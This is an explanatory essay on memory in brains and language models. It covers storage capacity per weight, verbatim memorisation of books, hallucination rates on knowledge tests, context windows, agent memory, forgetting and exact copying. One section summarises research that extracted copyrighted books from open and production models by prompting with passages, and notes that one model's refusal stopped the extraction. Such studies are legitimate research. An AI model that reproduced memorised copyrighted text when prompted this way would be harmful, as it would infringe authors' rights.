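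A brain emulation would take up far more storage than the information it could recall. The file for the emulated accountant would have to record the strength of every synapse, so it might fill hundreds of terabytes. The accountant would still recall only what the original had retained, which on Landauer's estimate would fit on a cheap memory stick.

### How facts get into weights

Weights are more like synapses than like files. Suppose a language model's training text contains the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima". Training on that sentence once makes "Lima" only slightly more probable after "The capital of Peru is". After training on many sentences that connect Peru with Lima in different words, the network gives "Lima" a high probability whenever the text calls for the Peruvian capital.

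A computer saves a file by writing it once, in a place of its own, and can read back the same bits a year later. Training a network instead changes a great many weights at a time, and each weight also contributes to other facts, to grammar and to whatever arithmetic the network can do. A fact such as the capital of Peru therefore has no location of its own in the network. Learning something new can weaken what the network learned earlier, and the network may retain almost nothing of a fact that occurs only once in the training text.

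The network also can't look up a fact except by reading text that leads to it, so language models are naturally good at recall from a cue. Many descriptions of a student who murders a pawnbroker will make *Crime and Punishment* the most probable title, even if they share no words with the novel.

### Measuring a network's capacity

It is hard to measure how much a network has memorised, because it may give the right answer without having memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" The model may have memorised the 31 digits or calculated them.

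To rule out calculation, the researchers trained networks on random strings. These have no patterns that a network could use to work out the next piece, so the network can predict a string only if it has memorised that string. Each string had 64 pieces, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each piece therefore carries 11 bits of information, and each string carries 704.

After training the network, the researchers calculated how many bits someone who had it would still need to write down each string. A network that has learnt nothing about a string gives each piece a probability of 1 in 2,048, so each piece takes 11 bits. If the network gives every correct piece a probability of one half, each piece takes one bit. The whole string then takes 64 bits instead of 704, so the network must be holding the other 640.

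Morris and colleagues repeated this with larger and larger sets of strings. At first each network memorised every string, so the total information it held grew with the set. For a network with 6.86 million weights, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Across networks of different sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

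At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights would hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. That is about 3,600 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for a human lifetime, but far less than the text used in training. Morris and colleagues mention a model trained on 15 trillion pieces of text. At about four characters a piece, that is 60 terabytes, more than 130 times what the trillion-weight model could hold. The model they mention has only 8 billion weights, so it has one bit of capacity for every 520 pieces of text.

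A trillion weights is a long way from the networks that the researchers measured. The largest in these experiments had 20 million, so the calculation assumes that the same figure applies to a network 50,000 times as big. Other experiments give lower figures even for small networks:

- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight.
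- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured small sets of extra weights added to finished models. They held up to 2 bits per weight, and might have held more with longer training.
- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4 bits. The lower end comes from an experiment in which networks learnt invented facts.

If each weight stores between 0.8 and 4 bits, a trillion weights hold between 100 and 500 gigabytes. Even the lower figure is 800 times Landauer's estimate of human memory.

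How much a network memorises also depends on how often it sees the material. Each of Morris and colleagues' training runs had a million steps of 2,048 strings, so a network saw every string in a set of four million about 500 times. In the run the researchers examined most closely, even this was not enough to fill the network, and they expected it to memorise more with further repetition. Developers of large models usually show them most of their text far fewer times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights and a hundred passes through the data to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia. A large model in ordinary use probably holds far fewer specific facts than it could.

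The ratio of 3,600 is also unfair to people, because it compares the most that a network can hold with what people learn at their usual rate. In principle, the brain could store more than the network. A trillion weights of 16 bits each come to 2 terabytes, while the synapse estimate for the brain is 6 to 590 terabytes. But on these estimates, the network can recall a much larger share of what it could store.

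### Books held in weights

A network that cannot hold all its training text may still hold parts of it word for word. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights has room for about half a million novels of 500,000 bits each, if it stores nothing else. Whether models actually contain any novels became an important question in copyright lawsuits. Some authors argued that language models are giant copying machines, and the companies replied that models contain only statistical correlations.

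In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that developers had used to train several of the models. They gave a model 50 tokens (about 38 words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated the test every ten characters through to the end of the book.

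The table gives results for the first Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Each percentage is the share of the book that fell within continuations with at least the stated probability. The Llama models are Meta's, and Pythia is a smaller research model.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
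| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A 1% probability is very high for so long a passage. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each of the 50 pieces right, it would get all of them right only 0.5% of the time.

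Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers could get it to produce a near-perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book by giving it just the first few words. But for most of the 200 books, they recovered less than 2% of the text, even when they counted every continuation with a probability of at least 0.1%. In a random sample of passages from the entire collection, the model could continue only about 0.6%.

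Nobody fully understands why a model memorises one book and not another. Repetition is probably the main reason, since people often quote Harry Potter and *1984* on the web but rarely quote *Sandman Slim*. The number of weights alone does not determine how much a model memorises. Llama 1 65B has nearly as many weights as Llama 3.1 70B, but it memorised about a quarter of the Harry Potter book, while the newer model memorised nine tenths.

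The researchers also checked that the models were not arriving at the right words by chance. They ran the test on Phi 4, which its developers had not trained on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 reproduced only widely repeated quotations from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, such as verses from the King James Bible. The researchers also tried the Llama models on a novel published after training had ended. Every continuation had a probability below one in a quadrillion, except for the copyright notice and some popular quotes.

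How much of its training text a model can reproduce depends on the cue. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the opening passage in steps from 25 pieces to 800, the models could continue more of each book that they had seen in training, though each increase helped less than the last. Some of the text was therefore stored in the weights but needed a longer cue, while other passages did not come out with any of the lengths tested. Similarly, people can sometimes sing the second verse of a song only after starting from the first.

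Counting only exact matches misses part of what a model has memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports passages that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly under the test's settings, but an 80% to 90% chance of reproducing with at most five small changes. People misremember quotations in much the same way, but a disk does not, because it has no tendency to replace a word with a more usual one.

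Commercial models also hold long passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. These shares count only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. They recovered 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but that model refused to continue after the first chapter, so the low figure may reflect its refusal training rather than what its weights contain. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a good basis for ranking them.

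Ahmed and colleagues also recovered little of most books. They tried thirteen, and in most of their experiments they recovered 10% or less of the text. The main exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from which they got almost the full text of four books, two of them out of copyright.

People can memorise a whole book. Many Muslims can recite the entire Quran, which is about as long as the first Harry Potter book (about 77,000 words), though learning it takes years of daily practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorised several books that nobody set out to teach it. But a person who has learnt the Quran knows which text they have memorised and can reliably recite all of it, while a model's developers can find out which books it has memorised only by testing it.

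### Why models guess

A language model produces an answer in the same way whether or not it has the fact in its weights. Suppose somebody asks for an obscure chemist's date of birth. If the date appeared often enough in the training text, the network assigns it nearly all the probability. If not, the network has still learnt that the answer should be a date, so it spreads the probability over many dates. The software picks one, which looks to the reader exactly like a remembered date. The model will answer "I don't know" only if training has made that a probable answer to such questions.

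Training often teaches models to guess when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Kalai and others that the usual tests cause this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while a blank earns none, so developers who train their models to do well on such tests train them to guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6 points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

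A model's network often contains some sign that an answer is unreliable, and the predictors that Wu and colleagues trained could usually detect it better than the model itself. Part of the problem is therefore that models do not use information that their networks contain.

### How often they guess

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, designed a test that deducts points for wrong answers. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The answers are short and precise, and normally only a specialist would know them. The models cannot use search or any other tool. They are told to answer only if confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

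One question is how much heat a ton of coal coke yields, in millions of British thermal units to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 counts as wrong, and a reply that the model is not sure of the value counts as no attempt.

The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is calculated as follows:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

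The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It excludes lucky guesses, because they count as correct answers.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's older Gemini 4 Argon.

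The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-6.2 Astra did not get right, so it does not mean that most of what the model says is false. If a model with that rate gets 70 questions out of 100 right, it gives wrong answers to about 18 of the other 30 and a partial answer or none to the remaining 12.

A model that knows more can therefore have a higher guessing rate without giving many more wrong answers. In the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%. Its net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) is 67, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. That is a little over half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The same arithmetic gives the approximate figures for the other models in the table.

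| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% |

Which of these models has the better memory depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 31 more questions right out of 100 than Gemini 4 Argon, but also about 10 more wrong. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Argon would be safer for drug doses or legal deadlines, where an error can do far more harm than that.

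A low rate does not prove that a model can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, but with only 1.7 billion weights it can hold few specialist facts, so it may have achieved that rate by declining nearly everything. Argon's result is more impressive because it also answers almost half the questions correctly.

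Models have improved quickly on this test. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a guessing rate of 81%, so it gave a wrong answer to about half of all the questions. Only three of the 36 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. The current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the improvement since then is probably larger than the difference in scores.

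### Where present models are ahead of people

The best models can store far more than any person can remember without equipment. Landauer's figure and the measurements of weights both have large margins of error, but the difference between them is larger. The test results also support this conclusion. An expert in tax law might beat Claude Fable 5.2 on tax law, but nobody is an expert in all 42 topics, and almost nobody could answer 79% of such questions without looking anything up. Someone with a search engine could find many of the answers, but much more slowly.

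It is less clear whether models or people recall text more accurately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reproduce a few famous books far better than an ordinary reader, who remembers the story but forgets most of the wording. Neither can reproduce more than scraps of most books. Someone who has memorised a text will probably reproduce it more reliably than a model trained on it. No current model can recall all of its training text the way a disk can return a file.

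Models can probably recall a wider range of things from text cues than any person can. They can identify a novel, a legal case or a chemical reaction from a vague description, in any field and in many languages. People also use cues such as faces, voices, smells and places, which they can remember for a very long time. Fifteen years after leaving school, people can recognise the names and faces of their classmates with about 90% accuracy. The tests of language models described here don't measure this kind of memory.

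Current models are not generally better than people at recognizing what they don't know. Most people would say they had no idea if they were asked for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place and told to answer only if confident. People do much worse when they think they know the subject, and sincere witnesses can be certain of things that never happened. A fair comparison would require people to take the same test with the same instructions. Argon's 4% may well match a cautious person's rate, and it shows that a language model doesn't have to guess. But Claude Fable 5.2, which knows the most, still gives a wrong answer to about half of the questions it can't get right.

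## Working memory, kept records and the use of forgetting

Working memory is what a mind holds ready for its current task, like the 282 that the emulated accountant had to remember while working out the second line of a multiplication. A mind can know a great many facts and still be able to think about only a few things at once. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom suggests that a digital mind with room for more than our four or five "chunks" might grasp intuitively what we can work out only by "plodding calculation".

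### What a chunk is

A chunk is a group of items that a person can treat as one because they already know the group. The letters F B I N A S A C I A are ten items, but someone who knows of the FBI, NASA and the CIA can treat them as three. The size of a chunk therefore depends on what is already in long-term memory. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could put back about sixteen pieces and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner, because the familiar groups were missing.

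This is why Bostrom warns against comparing working memory with a computer's memory chips. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds 128 billion bits, but a chunk has no fixed number of bits. "NASA" is only four letters, yet having it in mind makes rockets and moon landings easy to recall. Memory chips also just store their contents until the processor fetches them, so they are more like a sheet of paper on a desk than like things a person has in mind. The emulated accountant would have room for four or five chunks in working memory however much memory the computer had.

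Giving a mind a larger working memory would require redesigning it, and the difficulty depends on what the mind does with the items it holds. A computer can easily compare every pair, since five items make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225. But if the mind has to consider the items in every possible order, even a small increase requires much more computation, because five items allow 120 orders and ten allow 3,628,800. Nobody knows for certain why the human limit is so low. Bostrom may well be right that digital minds can exceed it, but his phrase "it is clear" is too strong.

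### How a context window works

A language model's nearest equivalent to working memory is its context window. Windows of a million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) are now common among leading models. That is about 760,000 words, or ten books the length of the first Harry Potter.

In the standard design, each layer of the network calculates two lists of numbers for every token it reads. One is a key, which works like a label, and the other is a value, which contains the information to pass on. When the model is about to write the next token, the layer also calculates a query and compares it with every key in the window. It multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, which gives a score *s* for each token. The layer then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

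share of token *i* = e<sup>*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup> ÷ (the sum of e<sup>*s*</sup> over all tokens in the window)

Finally, it adds up the values, each weighted by its share. Researchers call this process attention. It looks things up by similarity, whereas a disk looks them up by address.

A model's context window keeps the first line of a long document as exactly as the last, and the model can copy either word for word. But the model divides its attention among all the tokens in the window. Suppose one token is relevant and all the others have equal, lower attention scores. The table shows the relevant token's share of attention when its score is 8 or 16 points higher than the others'.

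| Tokens in the window | 8 points higher | 16 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 98.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 89.9% |

These scores are invented, and real models do many such lookups in every layer. Still, the arithmetic may explain why a model finds a strong match, such as a repeated phrase, in a long text but misses a weaker association.

### Finding a phrase and combining facts

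Early tests of long context windows used questions that nearly repeated the wording of a sentence hidden in a long text. Models soon did very well at this. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the matching words. In one example, the hidden sentence is that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model must connect the opera house with the city. A harder version replaces Dresden in the question with Saxony, the German state that contains it, which adds another step.

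"NoLiMa: Long-Context Evaluation Beyond Literal Matching" tested twelve models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. All did well on texts of under a thousand tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve scored less than half as well as they had on short texts. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, but its score still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Later studies disagree about the cause of the difficulty. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the test to texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentences it relied on. In one version, a sentence in the text contradicts common knowledge, so a model that answers from its weights will answer incorrectly. The study attributes the difficulty to failure to find the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that long texts impair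 performance even when a model finds everything it needs. Both findings can be true, since a model may miss a sentence in one case and find it but reason badly in another.

*General Decision Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, still fell as texts grew longer, with losses beyond 16,000 tokens. Both made least use of evidence near the middle of the text. People similarly remember words at the beginning and end of a list better than those in the middle.

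As the text gets longer, accuracy falls most on questions that draw on several parts of it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested eleven models on sets of documents and found that accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. Qwen3 Coder's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% on questions that required combining several documents. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 invented answers to nearly three quarters of the questions about things that did not exist.

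The best current models have largely solved the problem of finding a particular passage in a long text. In the MRCR test, a long conversation might contain eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the sixth poem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a nearly perfect score for the new model, even when the conversation is close to a million tokens long. Willison (2026) commented in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the continuing difficulties with long texts.

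The GraphWalks test better measures how well a model combines facts. The text is a very long list of links between points with meaningless names. In easy questions, the model must find the points that link directly to a given point. In hard ones, it must find points several steps away, so each step depends on the one before. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, reports Anthropic's June 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.

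| Task | Model | Shorter text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce one of eight similar items | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3 (512,000–1 million) |
| Reproduce one of eight similar items | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256,000–512,000) | 73.8 (512,000–1 million) |
| Follow links for several steps | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| Follow links for several steps | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
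| Find direct links | Claude Mythos 5 | – | 97.5 (1 million) |

At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on direct links but 79.4 when it had to follow links through several steps. The text was equally long in both cases, so most of the difference must come from combining the links. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap.

These models are far better than an unaided person at finding things in a long text. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 51 hours to read a million tokens, and hardly anyone could then recite the sixth of eight similar poems. But someone with the file and a search function could find the poem in a minute or so.

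None of this is yet the intuitive grasp that Bostrom had in mind, which would require a model to see what follows from thousands of facts together without working through them. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that models answered questions about totals over long records better when software calculated the totals for them than when they read all the records directly. Models that read the records got at most 43.1% of 174 questions right. In a larger comparison, software kept running totals as the records came in and gave the model only the result. A Qwen model then got 89.0% right with approximate totals and 93.0% with exact ones.

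### Remembering after the conversation ends

Even if a language model can perfectly recall everything in its context window, that window lasts only as long as the conversation. The model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it starts the next conversation with nothing from the last one unless a record exists outside the weights.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues judged poor long-term memory storage the most serious weakness of the models of that time. They divided human intelligence into ten abilities, worth 10% each, and scored AI models on tasks adapted from tests for people. GPT-4 got 27% in total and GPT-5 got 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the only ability on which GPT-5 scored nothing. The tasks were ordinary ones, such as remembering the name of someone the model had met the day before, the plot of last weekend's film or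 a grocery list. In the more detailed scores in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text, so it could hold a good deal in mind even though it didn't retain it afterwards.

Developers have three main ways to give a trained model a lasting memory. The simplest is to let it write notes to a file, which the surrounding software puts into the context window next time. Before Astra, OpenAI's programming agent Codex summarised its work whenever the window filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why an attempted repair had failed. OpenAI says Astra can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

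Keeping records greatly improved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns the workings of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. Willison reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the test's default software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and summarises long sessions. The run with OpenAI's software also cost less.

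Document search suits larger collections. A program cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It does the same with the question, then copies the passages with the most similar lists into the window. In repeated search, the model reads the first results and decides what to search for next. *SagaScale* (2026) tested models with questions about whole novels and compared a single search, repeated searches and reading the entire book. All three methods did worse on longer books, but performance declined least with repeated searches.

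The remaining way is to update the weights, as a brain changes its synapses. This could teach a model new skills as well as new facts, but it can also ruin earlier abilities that depend on the same weights, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest putting new experience into a small added set of weights. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" on Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* podcast. He has a stake in being right, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually.

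### Learning on the job in 2026

Storing experience is easier than learning from it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures the difference with sequences of related tasks. In one, an agent answers forty questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure names and inconsistent formats (some prices are in cents, others in dollars). It can make up to fifteen exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses. An agent that remembers what it has worked out should need fewer queries as it goes on. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, which makes some of what the agent has learnt wrong.

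A strong model may do well at such tasks without learning anything. To isolate the learning, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question:

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The highest measured gain was 25.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a list of lessons, ranked tenth with 8.6% and cost more than any other system.

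Agents often kept wrong early conclusions despite evidence against them, but they also relied too much on the latest tasks and neglected older experience that still applied.

Astra came out after these tests, and its result on ARC-AGI-3 with kept records suggests that the score would now be higher, though there is no comparable figure to show by how much. Researchers were still building new tests in November 2026, including *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which follows agents through a series of machine-learning research projects, and *Continual-ARC* (2026), which covers a simulated working lifetime. An agent with notes can remember a grocery list until tomorrow, so a score of zero would no longer be accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues would object that notes and search are workarounds for a missing ability. This disagreement is much like the one about Otto's notebook.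 On either view, present agents do not learn a job over months as reliably as a good new employee does.

### People who remember too much

If engineers solved all this, a digital mind could keep everything it ever experienced. Whether that would make it think better is less obvious.

The best-known case that casts doubt on the value of a near-perfect memory is Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian journalist whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for nearly thirty years. Shereshevsky could memorise a table of fifty digits in a few minutes and recall lists of words more than fifteen years later. He turned every item into a vivid image and often pictured the images along a familiar street. Luria once gave him a table whose rows were 1 2 3 4, 2 3 4 5, 3 4 5 6 and 4 5 6 7. Shereshevsky memorised it as a picture, digit by digit, without noticing the pattern. He found faces hard to recognise because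 expressions kept changing, and stories hard to follow because each word called up a separate image. When he worked as a stage performer, he worried that earlier tables would interfere with his memory of later ones, and he tried writing them down and burning the paper to forget them.

In Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious" (1942), a riding accident leaves Ireneo Funes able to remember every leaf he has seen. It bothers him that a dog seen from the side at 3.14 should have the same name as the dog seen from the front at 3.15. He also invents a separate name for every number, so that 7013 becomes "Máximo Pérez". These names have no digits, so someone using them could not add by columns and would have to remember each sum separately. The narrator suspects that Funes was not very capable of thought, since thinking requires ignoring differences.

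The story is fiction and Shereshevsky is a single case, so neither is strong evidence. His difficulties may also have come from his flood of images rather than from how long he retained things. People with highly superior autobiographical memory are another comparison. They can recall something from nearly every day of their lives and say what day of the week it was. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, a systematic review, describes the first modern case, a woman known as AJ, who called her remembering "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". But the ability is narrow, and according to the review these people do no better than others at memorising material in a laboratory.

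Their memories are not exact recordings either. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tested 20 people with this ability and 38 without it. One test used lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", which can lead people to remember "sleep" although it was not on the list. In another, participants saw photographs of an event and later read an account containing false details. Those with the ability were about as likely as the others to form false memories.

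Such misleading accounts produce what psychologists call the misinformation effect. *Time in mind* describes the classic experiment, in which people see a car accident at a stop sign, answer a question that mentions a yield sign, and later confidently report having seen the yield sign. The review gives three possible explanations. The false detail may overwrite the true one, both may survive with the false one easier to recall, or people may remember both but confuse where each came from.

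An exact digital record would prevent only the overwriting of memories. If a model misreads a document and saves its mistaken conclusion, the record will preserve the mistake exactly. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents can store their own reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts, which closely resembles how people confuse the sources of their memories.

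### Why forgetting can help

Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017) that memory exists to help an animal make good decisions, and that forgetting serves this purpose by weakening outdated information and stopping the animal from relying too heavily on the details of particular past events. Landauer, by contrast, treated memory like a telephone line from the past to the future, and on that view any loss is a defect.

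The argument about details is the same as the statistician's warning against overfitting, which means fitting a rule so closely to past cases that it captures their chance details. Suppose a bus journey takes 30 minutes on average, with random variation of typically 5 minutes. If someone predicts today's journey from one perfectly remembered day, that day's random variation adds to today's, and the typical error is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 minutes. Someone who has forgotten the individual journeys and remembers only the average of 25 days has a smaller typical error of √(5² + 5²/25), or about 5.1 minutes.

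Suppose a new bus lane cuts the average to 20 minutes. The old average is now ten minutes too high, and a person whose older memories fade will adjust sooner than one who weights all past days equally.

Both examples, however, concern how a mind uses its memories, and neither requires it to lose them. A digital mind could keep all 25 journeys and calculate the average when it needed one. It could set the old journeys aside after the bus lane opened and bring them back if the lane closed again, which a brain that had forgotten them couldn't do. Richards and Frankland's argument is therefore a strong objection to letting every memory influence every decision, but a weak objection to storing them all.

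Some recent evidence supports selective reading. *UNREAL* (2026) compared models that read a whole collection with models that received only selected passages. On one set of tasks, the models given selected passages answered better at every selection size tested.

An archive soon becomes too large to read in full. An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day accumulates 73 million in a year, enough to fill a million-token window 73 times. At OpenAI's standard price for Astra of $10 per million input tokens, rereading the whole archive would cost $730 per question.

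The emulated accountant's memories would fade as they do in a living brain, but the engineers could keep an archive of every signal that reached the simulated eyes and ears. To find a conversation from years ago, the accountant would have to search this archive much as we search old emails and videos.

### What the search has to do

When a system keeps everything, the hard part of remembering is finding the right record. A useful record may share no words with the question, as in the example of the opera house and Dresden, so the search can't rely on matching phrases alone. It also has to reject records that resemble the question but don't help answer it. *UNREAL* found that wrong passages chosen for their resemblance to the question confused models more than the same number of random passages did. Each such record kept in the archive is another chance for this mistake, and forgetting would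 have removed some of them.

Similarity alone cannot show whether a record is still true. A note about the database in Asawa and colleagues' test looks just as relevant after the tables have changed. The archive therefore needs dates, and the mind needs a way to notice that the world has changed and to mark older records as doubtful. It also needs to know whether each record is an observation, something a person said or the mind's own guess. Computers can store these labels exactly, which human memory does badly, but someone or something must first assign them correctly.

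Selection can also leave out too much. *AgentLongBench* (2026) gave agents long puzzles in which every earlier clue limits the possible answers. Models that kept the full history in the context window mostly beat versions with added memory systems, because those systems retrieved only some of the clues. One missing clue may make a puzzle impossible to solve, while a bus journey can be predicted almost as well from 24 remembered days as from 25.

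## What is exact about an exact copy of a mind

How a mind is organised matters less for copying than for arithmetic or memory, but "an exact copy" can mean several things. Suppose an engineer wants to copy a language model that has spent the morning helping somebody plan a kitchen.

- Copying the weights gives a second model with the same knowledge and skills, but with no trace of the kitchen.
- Copying the running state as well gives a model that can carry on the conversation from the next word.
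- Reproducing behaviour means that the original and the copy answer the same question in the same words.

An engineer can succeed completely with the weights and the running state and still find that the two models answer differently.

### How a file stays the same

Suppose a computer stores a 0 as 0 volts and a 1 as 1 volt, and every copy adds random noise of typically 0.1 volts. A machine that copied the voltage itself would pass the noise on. After 100 successive copies, the typical error would be 0.1 × √100, or 1 volt, and nobody could reliably tell a 1 from a 0. A digital machine checks whether the voltage is above or below 0.5 and then writes a fresh 0 or 1, so the hundredth copy starts from as clean a signal as the first.

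Noise can still push a bit past the halfway mark. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, noise of five times the typical size in the wrong direction occurs about once in 3.5 million bits, and noise of ten times the typical size about once in 10<sup>23</sup>. Engineers can therefore make errors far rarer by doubling the margin.

A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each takes 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Makers of large hard drives for data centres commonly specify at most one unrecoverable read error per 10<sup>15</sup> bits. At that rate, reading the file once produces 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> = 0.008 errors on average, or one error in every 125 copies. The limit is ten times higher for many desktop drives and ten times lower in the industry standard for data-centre solid-state drives. These figures are upper limits rather than measured averages. They count blocks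 that the drive reports it cannot read, so the copying program normally gets an error message instead of a wrong bit.

A bit that changes without an error message is more troublesome. This can happen in a cable, in memory or through a software bug, and a checksum can detect it. The simplest checksum adds up the digits. The correct answer to the accountant's multiplication, 4,042, has a digit sum of 10, so a copy that reads 4,052 fails the check because its digits add up to 11. A copy that reads 4,402 would pass, however, because swapping digits doesn't change the sum. Programs therefore use better functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one bit of the file changes about half of the fingerprint's bits, and a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10<sup>77</sup> of matching the original's fingerprint.

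With 0.008 errors per copy, two attempts in a row would fail only about once in 16,000 times, and the program can keep trying.

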